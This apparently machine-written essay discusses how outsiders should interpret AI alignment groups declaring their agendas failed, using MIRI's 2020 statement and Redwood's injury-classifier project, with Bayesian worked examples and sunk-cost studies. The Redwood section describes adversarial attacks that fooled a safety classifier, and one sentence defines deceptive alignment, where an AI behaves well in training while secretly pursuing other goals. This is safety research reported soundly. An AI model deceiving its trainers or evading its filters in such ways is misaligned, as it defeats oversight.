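# When an AI alignment group says its own research agenda has failed: biases in the verdict and how far outsiders should follow it

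## What a group reports when it calls its own agenda a failure

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than their builders. The field has no settled method, and different groups pursue different approaches. A group's research agenda is its sustained work on one approach, which is larger than a single project or paper. Occasionally a group issues a verdict, a public statement that its own agenda has failed or no longer deserves its main effort.

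Outsiders, meaning researchers, groups or funders who took no part in the work, then have to decide what to make of the verdict. The people who did the work know a great deal that outsiders cannot see, but they also have salaries, reputations and years of effort at stake, any of which can bias what they say and when they say it. How far outsiders should follow the verdict depends first on exactly what the group has claimed, which is often less than the word "failed" suggests.

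### MIRI's statement of December 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), recounts its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", mathematical work on what it means for a system to reason, decide and model itself when it is a small part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new research directions that involved more engineering, and these are the ones that failed.

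In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, described the institute's research. The most ambitious part was a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks by making many small corrections to their internal values. Soares wanted a method that people could see into and steer from the start, and he did not expect it to match ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. MIRI's researchers also tried to find parts of cognition that could be transparent as cognition, without going back to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. They also ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than earlier researchers had put into software, and wrote much of the code in the programming language Haskell.

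Soares was hopeful in 2018. A predecessor of this work had begun about three years earlier from the intuitions of his colleague Benya Fallenstein, when nobody knew whether they would prove fruitful. By 2018, he wrote, none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon", and some thought it might eventually provide a way to approach the entire list of basic alignment problems. In December 2019 MIRI still described "steady progress", but expressed disappointment about concrete results.

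A year later, MIRI (2020) published the verdict in its year-end strategy update. Bourgon, then chief operating officer, reported limited progress in the research that the leadership had been most excited about, and quoted Soares, who wrote that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts there".

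Soares called the work a failure because its chances had dropped below the level at which he and Yudkowsky would give it most of their time, not because he thought it was impossible. A project can fall below that level and still have a fair amount of promise. Bourgon reported a few paragraphs later that many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought somebody might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach. The objection to a rescue was that it would take time away from the search for better plans. A member of MIRI's staff later described two standards for judging an idea. Late in 2020 the leadership concluded that the work no longer offered significant hope, which MIRI requires before it puts all its effort into an idea. The work might still offer the "tiny scrap of hope" that is enough for MIRI to want an idea funded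 somewhere.

Soares also said he did not know the cause. It might have been poor implementation by MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the theory. Each would mean something different for outsiders. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, another team could do better. If the domain is simply hard, another team should expect to be slow as well, but might succeed with more people or more years. Only a flaw in the theory would mean the agenda could not work for anyone, and Soares did not say that he had found one.

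Part of the reason for losing hope, Soares wrote, was that the work seemed to be going too slowly given when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. With limited time, it made sense to abandon a slow project for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. That argument is sound given his timeline, but somebody who thought AGI was forty years away could accept every fact MIRI had about its rate of progress and still see a promising long-term programme.

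Where Soares had written "largely failed", MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), sent to subscribers at the end of the month, reported "less concrete progress than we expected". It announced that the institute was scaling the work back while it looked for more promising approaches. The two descriptions are consistent, but readers would probably have thought the project was dead if they saw only Soares's phrase, and disappointing if they saw only the newsletter.

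### Evidence, judgement, decision, advice

A verdict can contain the evidence the group gathered, its judgement of the research direction, its decision about its own staff, and its advice to other people. Outsiders tend to treat these together, but it helps to assess them separately.

MIRI's evidence was that the work had produced little for the time spent on it. Neither Soares nor Bourgon reported a theorem that ruled the approach out, or an experiment with a clearly negative result. Outsiders could check almost none of this because MIRI kept the technical details private, and it would have been hard to check anyway. In 2018 Soares had described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense by accident. He conceded that, for the time being, people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments,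 with only weak support from demonstrations. The agenda therefore had no clear test of success, and so none of failure. MIRI relied on experienced people's impression that the work was not progressing, which is real but soft evidence.

The judgement went beyond the evidence of slow progress, because it also relied on MIRI's beliefs about how near AGI was and how hard alignment would be. MIRI was, and remained, pessimistic about nearly every approach in the field. An outsider who holds different beliefs about AGI timing and the difficulty of alignment can accept the evidence without accepting the judgement.

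What MIRI did with its people also depended on what else they could be doing. A group with the same evidence but no better use for its staff might reasonably have changed nothing. MIRI's research leaders moved much of their attention to looking for new paths. Some staff left because the institute was turning away from the kind of work that suited them, some tried to rescue the 2017 research, and others went on to different experiments. Even inside MIRI, then, the verdict did not lead to a single course of action, and Bourgon confirms in a later history that the institute was still supporting the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

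Nobody at MIRI told other researchers to avoid working on new foundations for optimisation, or asked funders to stop paying for such work. This is easy to miss because "this failed" sounds like "don't try this". An outsider who treats the failure as a reason not to try is assuming that their own skills, timelines and alternatives are close enough to MIRI's for the same choice to be right. That assumption is sometimes correct, but it is the outsider's and not part of what MIRI reported.

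These components can also appear without any claim of failure. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave the institute and continue its research independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. The announcement combined a judgement about the research with a staffing decision, and lack of time was again a major reason. But MIRI praised what the team had produced, and had first considered redirecting the team or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding. An outsider who described both the 2020 and 2024 announcements as "MIRI gives up on an agenda" would be grouping a project that its own leader said had largely failed with one that MIRI's leaders thought good but too slow.

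A verdict of failure doesn't settle whether the 2017 research was worth starting. Under MIRI's late 2025 fundraising appeal, a commenter asked which of its past projects had failed but were justified by what it knew at the time. An employee, giving a personal opinion and not MIRI's position, replied that the big research push had been "absolutely the right bet" and had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The employee described it as an ambitious, many-person project on a speculative idea that had a shot at being amazing. That description fits the 2017 research, but the employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, while MIRI gives 2017 to 2020, so there is a little doubt that they are the same project. The push could have been both a good bet and a failure. Someone who takes on projects with a one-in-three chance of success should expect to announce many failures, and each announcement by itself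 is poor evidence that they choose badly. But people would like to believe that their employer's largest project was a good bet, and outsiders have no record of the other bets to check this against.

### How a verdict's scope grows in the retelling

The 2020 statement covered one set of research directions. MIRI's older agent foundations work had continued alongside them, as Soares had explained in 2018, and Bourgon listed new public results from other programmes in the 2020 update. But people outside MIRI misstated the scope almost as soon as they began to discuss the statement.

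A reader on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment work appears, opened a question thread titled *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*. They wrote that MIRI had apparently given up on its current main approach and was trying to figure out what to do next, so it might be worthwhile to collect alternatives. One person suggested a theory of how memes inhabit minds, and another proposed starting with models of viruses and cells and working up to powerful agents.

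A second reader disagreed, reading the update to mean that MIRI had dropped some secret attempt at a different type of AI and was still pursuing agent foundations. The asker replied by quoting MIRI's statements about "regrouping" and possibly committing to an entirely new approach, which sounded to the asker as though most of the effort would go into something totally new. A member of MIRI's staff then clarified that the update was about scaling back the directions that began in 2017, and that work on agent foundations and closely related topics was continuing as before.

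The asker had been using "agent foundations" broadly, for any research that seeks a basic understanding of agency, while MIRI used it for a particular agenda it had published in 2014. In the broad sense, the asker was more or less right. The asker then changed the post's wording to "understanding agency" and added a note about the ambiguity. The asker had read the update closely enough to quote it. The misreading came from a label that covered both the abandoned and the surviving work, and from a passage about regrouping that described the leadership's mood and so seemed to apply to everything.

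MIRI's verdict covered only the 2017 research directions, but it also seems to justify a modest downgrade of its older agenda, agent foundations. Soares had said in 2018 that the new work attacked the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone who wasn't excited by MIRI's earlier results in logic and decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by it either. If the 2017 research failed because of a flaw in this shared way of thinking, the older agenda is in trouble too. If it failed because MIRI built the software badly, the older agenda is hardly affected, since it was mostly pen-and-paper mathematics. Soares couldn't say which it was, so the downgrade should certainly be smaller than the one for the 2017 research.

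This kind of scope creep continued after 2020. In another forum discussion, one commenter wrote that MIRI had stopped all funding of safety research because the work could not produce results soon enough, and that MIRI's experience and track record should affect how others saw the less popular approaches to AI safety. Another commenter agreed that the work MIRI had been funding was unlikely to yield many useful results, but reasonably objected to generalising to all agent foundations research, and named several mathematical programmes that, as far as they knew, MIRI's two leaders had never considered. MIRI had by then made policy and communications its priorities, but the first commenter had also exaggerated the change. Duleba (2026), who had recently left MIRI after running its communications team, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that the institute "never stopped" doing technical alignment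 research, which had only become a much smaller part of its work.

Two leaders had lost enough hope in one project to move their main efforts elsewhere. The claim grew with each retelling, and in the last version an institute had abandoned technical research and expected others to follow.

### From a verdict to a probability

An outsider who correctly understands the scope of the verdict still has to decide how much to change their mind, and probability theory has a standard way of doing this.

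An outsider might start by giving an agenda a 30% chance of working. This is their prior, the probability they assign before seeing the group's verdict. They then need to estimate how likely the group is to declare failure in two cases. If the agenda is a dead end, they might say 50%, since many groups on a hopeless track carry on or drift away quietly. If it would have worked, they might say 10%, since groups sometimes lose heart too early or botch a good idea. With these estimates, the verdict is five times as likely if the agenda is a dead end as if it would have worked. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the verdict is as evidence.

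The easiest way to see what follows is to imagine a hundred such agendas. Thirty would work and seventy are dead ends. Of the thirty, the groups declare failure on three. Of the seventy, they declare failure on thirty-five. An outsider who hears a verdict is therefore looking at one of thirty-eight agendas, three of which would have worked, and three in thirty-eight is about 8%. In symbols:

P(works | verdict) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.03 / 0.38 ≈ 0.08

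The effect of the likelihood ratio is easier to see in odds. Before the verdict, the odds against the agenda are 7 to 3. Multiplying them by the ratio of 5 gives 35 to 3, which is the same 8%.

A group's silence is also evidence. If the group keeps working and issues no verdict, its agenda is one of the other sixty-two, of which twenty-seven would work, so the outsider's estimate rises from 30% to about 44%. Because a verdict of failure would lower the estimate, the absence of one, where the group could have issued it, must raise it. The estimate falls to 8% in 38% of cases and rises to about 44% in the other 62%, so it still averages 30%. An outsider who lowers their estimate when groups confess failure but never raises it when groups persist will, over the years, become too pessimistic about agendas in general.

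The result also depends heavily on where the outsider starts. With the same group and the same verdict:

| Prior that the agenda would work | After a verdict of failure | After continued work and no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 30% | 8% | 44% |
| 60% | 23% | 73% |
| 90% | 64% | 94% |

Two people can take a group's verdict equally seriously and still disagree about whether its agenda is more likely than not to work.

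All of this rests on assumptions, and MIRI's case casts doubt on most of them. The figures of 30%, 50% and 10% are illustrative, not measured. Only the ratio between the last two matters for the effect of a verdict, so a group that declares failure on 25% of its dead ends and 5% of its good agendas also moves the outsider from 30% to 8%. Its silence is weaker evidence because it so rarely declares failure, and an outsider who sees it carry on should move only from 30% to about 35%.

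The sums also treat an agenda as either working or not, though a real one can partly work, or work too late. The outsider has to define "works" before choosing the numbers, and the definition should fit the decision they face. If it means "would reach its goal if capable people kept at it for as long as it took", then a group that botches a good idea, or gives up because it thinks AGI is close, belongs among the three in thirty-eight. Soares named both possibilities, or very similar ones, so an outsider using this definition should suspect that 10% is too low for MIRI. If it means "would reach its goal in the next ten years", slow progress counts much more heavily against the agenda, and a ratio of five or higher looks fair.

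Applying the full ratio also assumes that the verdict is new information. MIRI had already admitted disappointment in December 2019. An outsider who lowered their estimate then cannot apply the full ratio a year later, because the lack of results they had already taken into account was part of what made the verdict likely. The ratio they need is how much likelier the verdict was if the agenda was a dead end than if it was not, given the earlier disappointment, and it is smaller.

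The 50% and 10% figures vary between groups and over time, and anything that makes people slower or quicker to admit failure changes one or both of them. If a group reliably recognised dead ends and almost never gave up on good ideas, its verdict would be close to decisive. If it were only twice as likely to declare failure on a dead end as on a good agenda, an outsider's probability that the agenda is good should fall from 30% to about 18%. If it were equally likely to declare failure on either, that probability should stay at 30%, however candid the announcement sounded.

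## What insiders know that outsiders do not

A verdict should change outsiders' views only to the extent that it contains information they have not already taken into account. The most obvious candidate is the group's private information, some of which is much easier to check than the rest.

Insiders know about unpublished results, such as experiments that never reached a paper, proofs that failed partway, and pilots that gave nothing worth writing up. They also know how well and how widely they tried the approach, including which variants they skipped because money or patience ran out. And people who have spent years on a problem develop a sense of whether the work is making progress, which they often can't fully explain.

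A group can share its results and an account of what it tried, but trained judgement is harder to pass on. MIRI's 2018 update gives the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few lines of mathematics. A group may therefore know that its agenda is failing without being able to prove it to anyone. But people remember Faraday because he was right. Others have had equally firm intuitions that nobody ever turned into equations, and for a long time an outsider can't tell which kind a group has.

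### More data or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall (2004) distinguished two reasons to defer to somebody's opinion in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, a paper about how a rational person's beliefs should follow objective chances. A database expert has more information than you do, like a friend who has just come in from the rain and can tell you about the weather. An analyst expert may know nothing that you don't, but is better at working out what the information supports, like a meteorologist reading the same chart as you.

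They call for different treatment. If a database expert knows everything you know and more, and reasons sensibly, you can simply adopt their probability. With an analyst expert, you should adopt the probability that they would give if they knew what you know. Writing E for everything the outsider knows, the two rules are:

Database expert: P(works | the group's probability is x) = x

Analyst expert: P(works | E, and the group's probability given E is x) = x

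The rules lead to different conclusions when an outsider has evidence that the group lacks. MIRI gave up on its 2017 research partly because of when its leaders expected AGI. Suppose an outsider has good evidence, which MIRI has not seen, that AGI is forty years away. An outsider who treats MIRI as an analyst expert should ask how promising Soares would think the research if he had that evidence too, and they can't learn that from the 2020 verdict.

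Most groups are a mixture, so how far a verdict should move outsiders depends on how much of it rests on information they lack. Suppose the outsider in the running example, who starts at 30%, read all of the group's papers before the verdict, judged them about twice as likely to come from a dead end as from a good agenda, and moved to 18%. The verdict's ratio of 5 was meant for somebody who had read nothing. The papers already account for a factor of 2, which leaves 2.5 for everything the group knows or sees that the outsider doesn't, and that moves the outsider from 18% to 8%. If the group had published everything, and the outsider can read such papers as well as the group can, the verdict adds nothing and they should stay at 18%.

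### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that began work on technical AI safety in 2021, was unusually open about a failure, so its case illustrates the different kinds of private information. One of its first projects was on adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, train the model on them, and repeat. The team wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never made a particular kind of mistake. They chose injuring a character in a story, which was easy for people to recognise but hard to define formally.

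In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used one language model to read three sentences of fan fiction and write a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely it was that the new sentence introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier mistook for safe ones. In the second, GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased those passages to make more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so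 far.

The classifier was already very reliable on ordinary text before adversarial training, mostly because the team could set a very strict threshold without making the stories noticeably worse. Of 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them before the training and two after it. With so few mistakes, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The classifier did become harder to fool, though. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a passage that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes.

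Redwood's blog post announcing these results presented the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals, much less likely. A reader asked whether the project had worked, since they had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and the effort needed to find a failure had only doubled. A member of the team agreed that they had hoped for more, but guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier, and that the tool sped up attacks about tenfold.

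When the team later measured the tool's effect, contractors were less than twice as fast with it, though the researchers still believed it helped much more with flagrant failures. The team member who made the guess had worked on the project and labelled it as a guess, but it was off by a factor of about six for the only version anybody timed. Trained judgement can be honest and well informed but still a poor substitute for a measurement that would have taken a few days.

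Redwood later added a note to the post saying that its tone had been too positive for somewhat weak results. Daniel Ziegler explained why in a September 2022 post under his forum name, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He reported that the project had fallen well short of its aim. The team still found failures by sampling at random, and adversarial training had not removed even flagrant ones. After about forty minutes with the tools, a colleague had produced a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly, to which the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury.

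Ziegler wrote that the team had not shown that adversarial training doesn't work, because its own choices might explain the failure. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while still describing an injury, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with its final tools. Contractors could therefore reuse the same few tricks, and the classifier may have learnt to recognise those tricks instead of injuries. The task also allowed failures that had little to do with alignment, since a small model might not understand that a sentence described an injury.

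One of his follow-up results supports this reading. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier judged more than 99% of one set of tool-assisted passages to be harmless, although contractors had labelled most passages of this kind injurious. The model had largely failed to learn what it was trained on, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model does. Redwood's researchers had a reason to prefer this explanation, because they still thought adversarial training was one of the most promising approaches. But it doesn't rest on their word alone, since the paper reports that contractors tended to write borderline examples and that the classifier was small, and Ziegler and colleagues linked their code and data.

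The stronger a group's attempt, the more outsiders can learn from its failure. Suppose a strong attempt reaches its target 60% of the time if the approach is sound, a weak attempt reaches it 10% of the time, and neither ever succeeds if the approach is a dead end. An outsider who starts out 30% confident that the approach is sound should drop to about 15% after a strong attempt fails, but only to about 28% after a weak one does. After three independent failures, they should be at about 3% if the attempts were strong and about 24% if they were weak. Attempts by the same team are never fully independent, because a blind spot in one is likely to turn up in the others.

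By Ziegler's account, Redwood's first attempt was relatively weak, and he thought the results gave little evidence about whether better execution in an easier setting might succeed. When a reader asked why the project was over if the team had so many ideas for fixing it, he answered that they could learn faster in simpler settings and that making all the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch.

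The team's second attempt is better evidence about the approach. In a comment during an argument about whether the first project had been a mistake, one of Redwood's outside advisers later wrote that the team had worked for several months in those simpler settings, made less progress than it wanted, and stopped pursuing the direction. Anyone who had read only the September retrospective would have known about the flawed first attempt but not the second, which had removed some of the flaws. Outsiders who want to know why a group gave up should therefore ask what it did after its last publication.

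### Whether outsiders could have known already

That argument began in 2023, when anonymous critics reviewed Redwood and claimed that anyone who knew the public research would have expected the project to fail. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying, without much success, to protect models against adversarial inputs. On RobustBench, a public benchmark, the best model classified fewer than half of the photographs in a standard collection correctly when an attacker could make barely perceptible changes to each one. Redwood had taken on a harder problem, because it put almost no limit on what an attacker could write. The critics thought that reading the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists would have saved considerable time and money.

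If they were right, Redwood had little private information about whether the project would work, and most of what it had was about why the project hadn't worked.

The adviser, a machine learning academic, replied that this standard would make any ambitious research programme look bad, because whenever such a project fails, somebody can tell a convincing story about why failure was obvious. Colleagues had advised against many of the projects that became the adviser's most successful, and could have told the same story had those failed. The adviser accepted that Redwood had executed the project badly. It had pursued two ambitious goals at once when one mattered much more, lost weeks to a problem that the literature had already covered, and should have decided to stop within a month or two. The critics then clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem, but thought the team should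 have brought a new idea to it.

A numerical example supports the adviser's main point. If experts would call failure predictable for 95 of every 100 ambitious projects that fail and for 90 of every 100 that succeed, then hearing them say so should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance of success only from 30% to about 29%. The critics were writing after the result was known. They could have made their claim much stronger with a forecast from before the project and examples of ambitious projects that the same method would have approved.

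The literature still matters, because it should inform an outsider's starting estimate. A decade of failed defences is a good reason to give a project like Redwood's a 10% chance of success instead of 30%, unless it has a new idea. In the running example, the verdict then lowers the outsider's estimate to 2%, and most of the pessimism comes from public evidence that they could have read.

The critics also wrote that some of their reviewers had seen Redwood's unpublished research, and that the published work was generally better. That bears directly on whether Redwood had useful unpublished results, but outsiders could not tell how much these reviewers had seen or what they stood to gain. *against anonymous hit pieces*, a reply on the same forum, accepted that anonymity can protect whistleblowers but objected that it also makes unfair accusations easy. Anonymous testimony about secret results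 deserves some weight, though less than the same testimony from a named person whose past judgements others can look up.

Outsiders can also misread public evidence. GPT-3 recognised the violence in the exploding-eyes passage once a reader prompted it to go through the text sentence by sentence. Redwood's chief executive pointed out that the attack had targeted a different model, so GPT-3's success was no surprise. The useful question was how easily someone could find a failure in any given model with the same tools. Insiders often know best what their own test measures, and they can explain it in a sentence.

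### When the evidence stays secret

MIRI's 2020 verdict is much harder to assess because the institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private. Under the policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Economists have an argument for treating such silence with suspicion. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose a hundred groups have unpublished work whose value is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and funders know the spread but not the value of each group's work. Groups can show their work at no cost and can't fake it. If every group stays silent, funders value each group's work at 5, the average. Groups whose work is worth more than 5 then gain by showing it. The average among the silent groups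 drops to 2.5, so groups above 2.5 show their work too, and this continues until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. Funders can therefore assume that a silent group has little to show.

The argument assumes that funders know the group has something it could show, and that showing it is easy. It also fails if some groups would stay silent however good their work was, as they would if they believed publication was dangerous. Suppose that half of the hundred groups sincerely believe this. Silent groups then include many with excellent work, and the process stops early, with funders valuing a silent group's work at about 4.1. If only a tenth of the groups believe it, the figure is about 2.4. The more common and sincere outsiders think such beliefs are, the less suspicious they will be of silence. However, groups with weak work can claim the same belief to hide it.

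MIRI's safety reason for withholding research was that a better theory of optimisation might help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. Soares argued that if MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes computation more trustworthy but no faster, it would be best to publish them widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which doesn't by itself tell anyone how to build an image classifier but was central to discovering the methods that do. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it had. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry in advance about the consequences of their ideas.

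The policy had other motives as well. MIRI was in a hurry, thought that half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, and wanted its researchers free from pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. These reasons would also appeal to a group with nothing to show. But MIRI announced the policy while it was optimistic and openly listed the drawbacks, including that prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. The policy had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint than before. This makes it unlikely that MIRI adopted secrecy to hide a failure, so its silence about results was only weak evidence that they were bad.

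Secrecy left outsiders unable to check MIRI's assessments of its own research, good or bad. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year" in which research "continued apace". In December 2020 the leadership reported that the same research had largely failed. An outsider who trusted both statements would have raised their estimate and then lowered it without seeing a result either time. The second assessment deserves more weight because it drew on another year and a half of work. But it came from the same leaders, who used the same kind of judgement and in 2018 had not expected the research to fail soon.

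The policy may also have made the judgement worse. MIRI expected to get less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and accepted this drawback. At the time of the verdict, some at the institute hoped somebody might still find and correct mistakes in its approach, but few outsiders knew enough about the work to look for them.

The disclosure argument also applies here. A group that announces failure would usually like to show that the approach was at fault rather than the team. A proof that the idea couldn't work would do that, save others the trouble of trying, and usually be safer to publish than a success. So if a group doesn't claim to have found such a flaw, it probably hasn't found one. Soares listed flaws in the theory only as one possible cause of the failure.

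MIRI's safety reason was also probably weaker by the time of the verdict than when it adopted the policy. In 2018 Soares argued that the danger of helping AI developers mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence them. He later gave up on the research partly because it was too slow given how soon he expected AGI. He had also said he was uncomfortable with plans that were safe only if AGI came soon, so this doesn't show that MIRI should have published everything. But outsiders could reasonably have asked in 2021 for a fuller account of what went wrong.

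Without such an account, MIRI's verdict rests mostly on trained judgement that outsiders cannot test. For an outsider asking whether the approach could work for capable people with enough time, a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems fairer than 5, and would lower their estimate from 30% to between 12% and 18%.

### Questions to put to a group

Outsiders can often find out what kind of information lies behind a verdict by asking the group directly. These questions are worth asking:

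- What have you seen that would surprise somebody who had read all your papers? If the answer is nothing, the group is at most an analyst expert, and the outsider should be careful not to count the published results twice.
- What did you work on after your last publication, and how did it go? In Redwood's case this would have uncovered the months of work in simpler settings.
- What result did you expect by now if the approach was sound, and did you write it down beforehand? Redwood had a target that it could clearly miss, and MIRI did not.
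- Which obvious variants did you not try, and what would you change if you started again? Ziegler could answer this in detail, which is a good sign that he understood the failure. A long list also means that the approach has had less of a test than the verdict might suggest.
- Who outside the group has seen the unpublished work, and do they agree with you? MIRI's policy left room for sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups, so secrecy from the public need not rule out an independent opinion.
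- If safety prevents you from publishing, which part is dangerous, and did you decide to keep it secret before you knew how it would turn out? A group can often describe how it failed, how many people worked on the problem and for how long without revealing the idea itself.
- When did you last judge that this research was going well, and what has changed since? This gives outsiders a small record of the group's judgement on the very question at issue.

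Some groups will answer most of these vaguely and still be right, because trained judgement is hard to put into words. Outsiders then have to rely on the group's record of earlier judgements, and if there is no record, they should lower their estimate only a little.

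## Sunk costs and the reluctance to stop

A group that suspects its agenda is failing may still be reluctant to stop, because people often find it hard to give up something they have worked on for years. Sunk costs are money, time and effort that nobody can get back. They shouldn't affect the decision to continue, because they stay the same whatever the group does next. Continuing because of them is the sunk cost fallacy. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already put much into it.

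Reluctance to stop makes verdicts of failure rarer. Only some kinds of reluctance also make each verdict more convincing, by requiring a group to see strong evidence of failure before it stops. How much a verdict should convince outsiders therefore depends on how people in this position behave.

### Good money after bad

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive of a struggling company who had to give an extra $10 million of research funding to one of two divisions. He then told them how the divisions had done over the next five years and gave them another $20 million to split between the two. Some students learnt that the division they had picked was still losing money while the other had recovered, and some learnt the reverse. Others did not make the first decision and were told that somebody else had made it.

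Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report in *Escalation Bias* that students who had initially chosen which division to fund gave it 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly, but only 46.0% if it had done well. The pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the choice. If research leaders behaved like this, a run of bad results would make them commit more to their agenda.

Armstrong and colleagues expected to find Staw's result in marketing too. They took his materials, changed the subject to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, students reinvested 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that Staw's students lacked the information to work out which division would earn more from the new money. A student could sensibly have backed either, so Staw had shown that bad news changed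 people's choices, but not that it made those choices worse.

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave a Polish translation of Staw's original scenario to 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had tested. How much money participants gave did not detectably depend on whether they had made the first choice themselves, and they gave slightly more to divisions that were doing well. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing, and having to defend a choice may be part of what makes people stick with it.

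Other tests of Staw's result were more favorable. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people did react differently to bad news when it meant a loss on an investment they had made themselves. The preregistered replications in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported his result.

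Where the effect does occur, it may simply reflect a preference for the chosen option. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who had made a choice liked the chosen option better, and that this preference accounted for all their extra persistence. Participants who had not made the choice but preferred the same option reinvested about as much. If this carries over to research, an outsider who loves an agenda may be as reluctant to give it up as the people who started it, and should be a little suspicious of their own reasons for rejecting the group's verdict that it has failed.

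The simpler claim, that people persist because they have already paid, has better support. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) sold season tickets for a university theatre at the full price of $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price customers used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discounted groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared in the second half of the season.

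Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running a company that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish it. Only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million to start developing such a plane.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the first group could complete a $10 million plane for $1 million, whereas the second would get only what $1 million could build. Arkes and Blumer tried to fix this by raising the price of the new plane to $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but those students had to spend ten times as much as the first group. Some of the 41 may therefore have been reasoning soundly about what the next $1 million would buy.

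The same objection applies to a result that would otherwise bear directly on verdicts. Students who had already invested in the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among students who had not. If that gap is a bias, past investment affects what people believe as well as what they do, and a group might sincerely report that its agenda is going better than it is.

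Knowing about the fallacy doesn't seem to help much. About a third of students chose a $100 ski trip over a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more, when they had already paid for both and could use only one. The share was about the same among economics students who had covered sunk costs that term. One proposed remedy is to judge people on how well they made a decision instead of how it turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a 1992 study found this reduced escalation, but that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the result in 2021.

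*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already spent more money and time. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and also found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. Those projects probably resemble research more than ski trips do. But any bias in which studies get published carries over into a meta-analysis, and many of these experiments used hypothetical stories. Białek and colleagues cite a study in which the same people honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the opposite when the researchers measured their behaviour.

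Past investment therefore probably makes people slower to stop, but it is doubtful that failure itself makes them invest more. None of these experiments involved a research group deciding whether to abandon an agenda, so applying their results to MIRI or Redwood takes some guesswork.

### Good reasons to carry on

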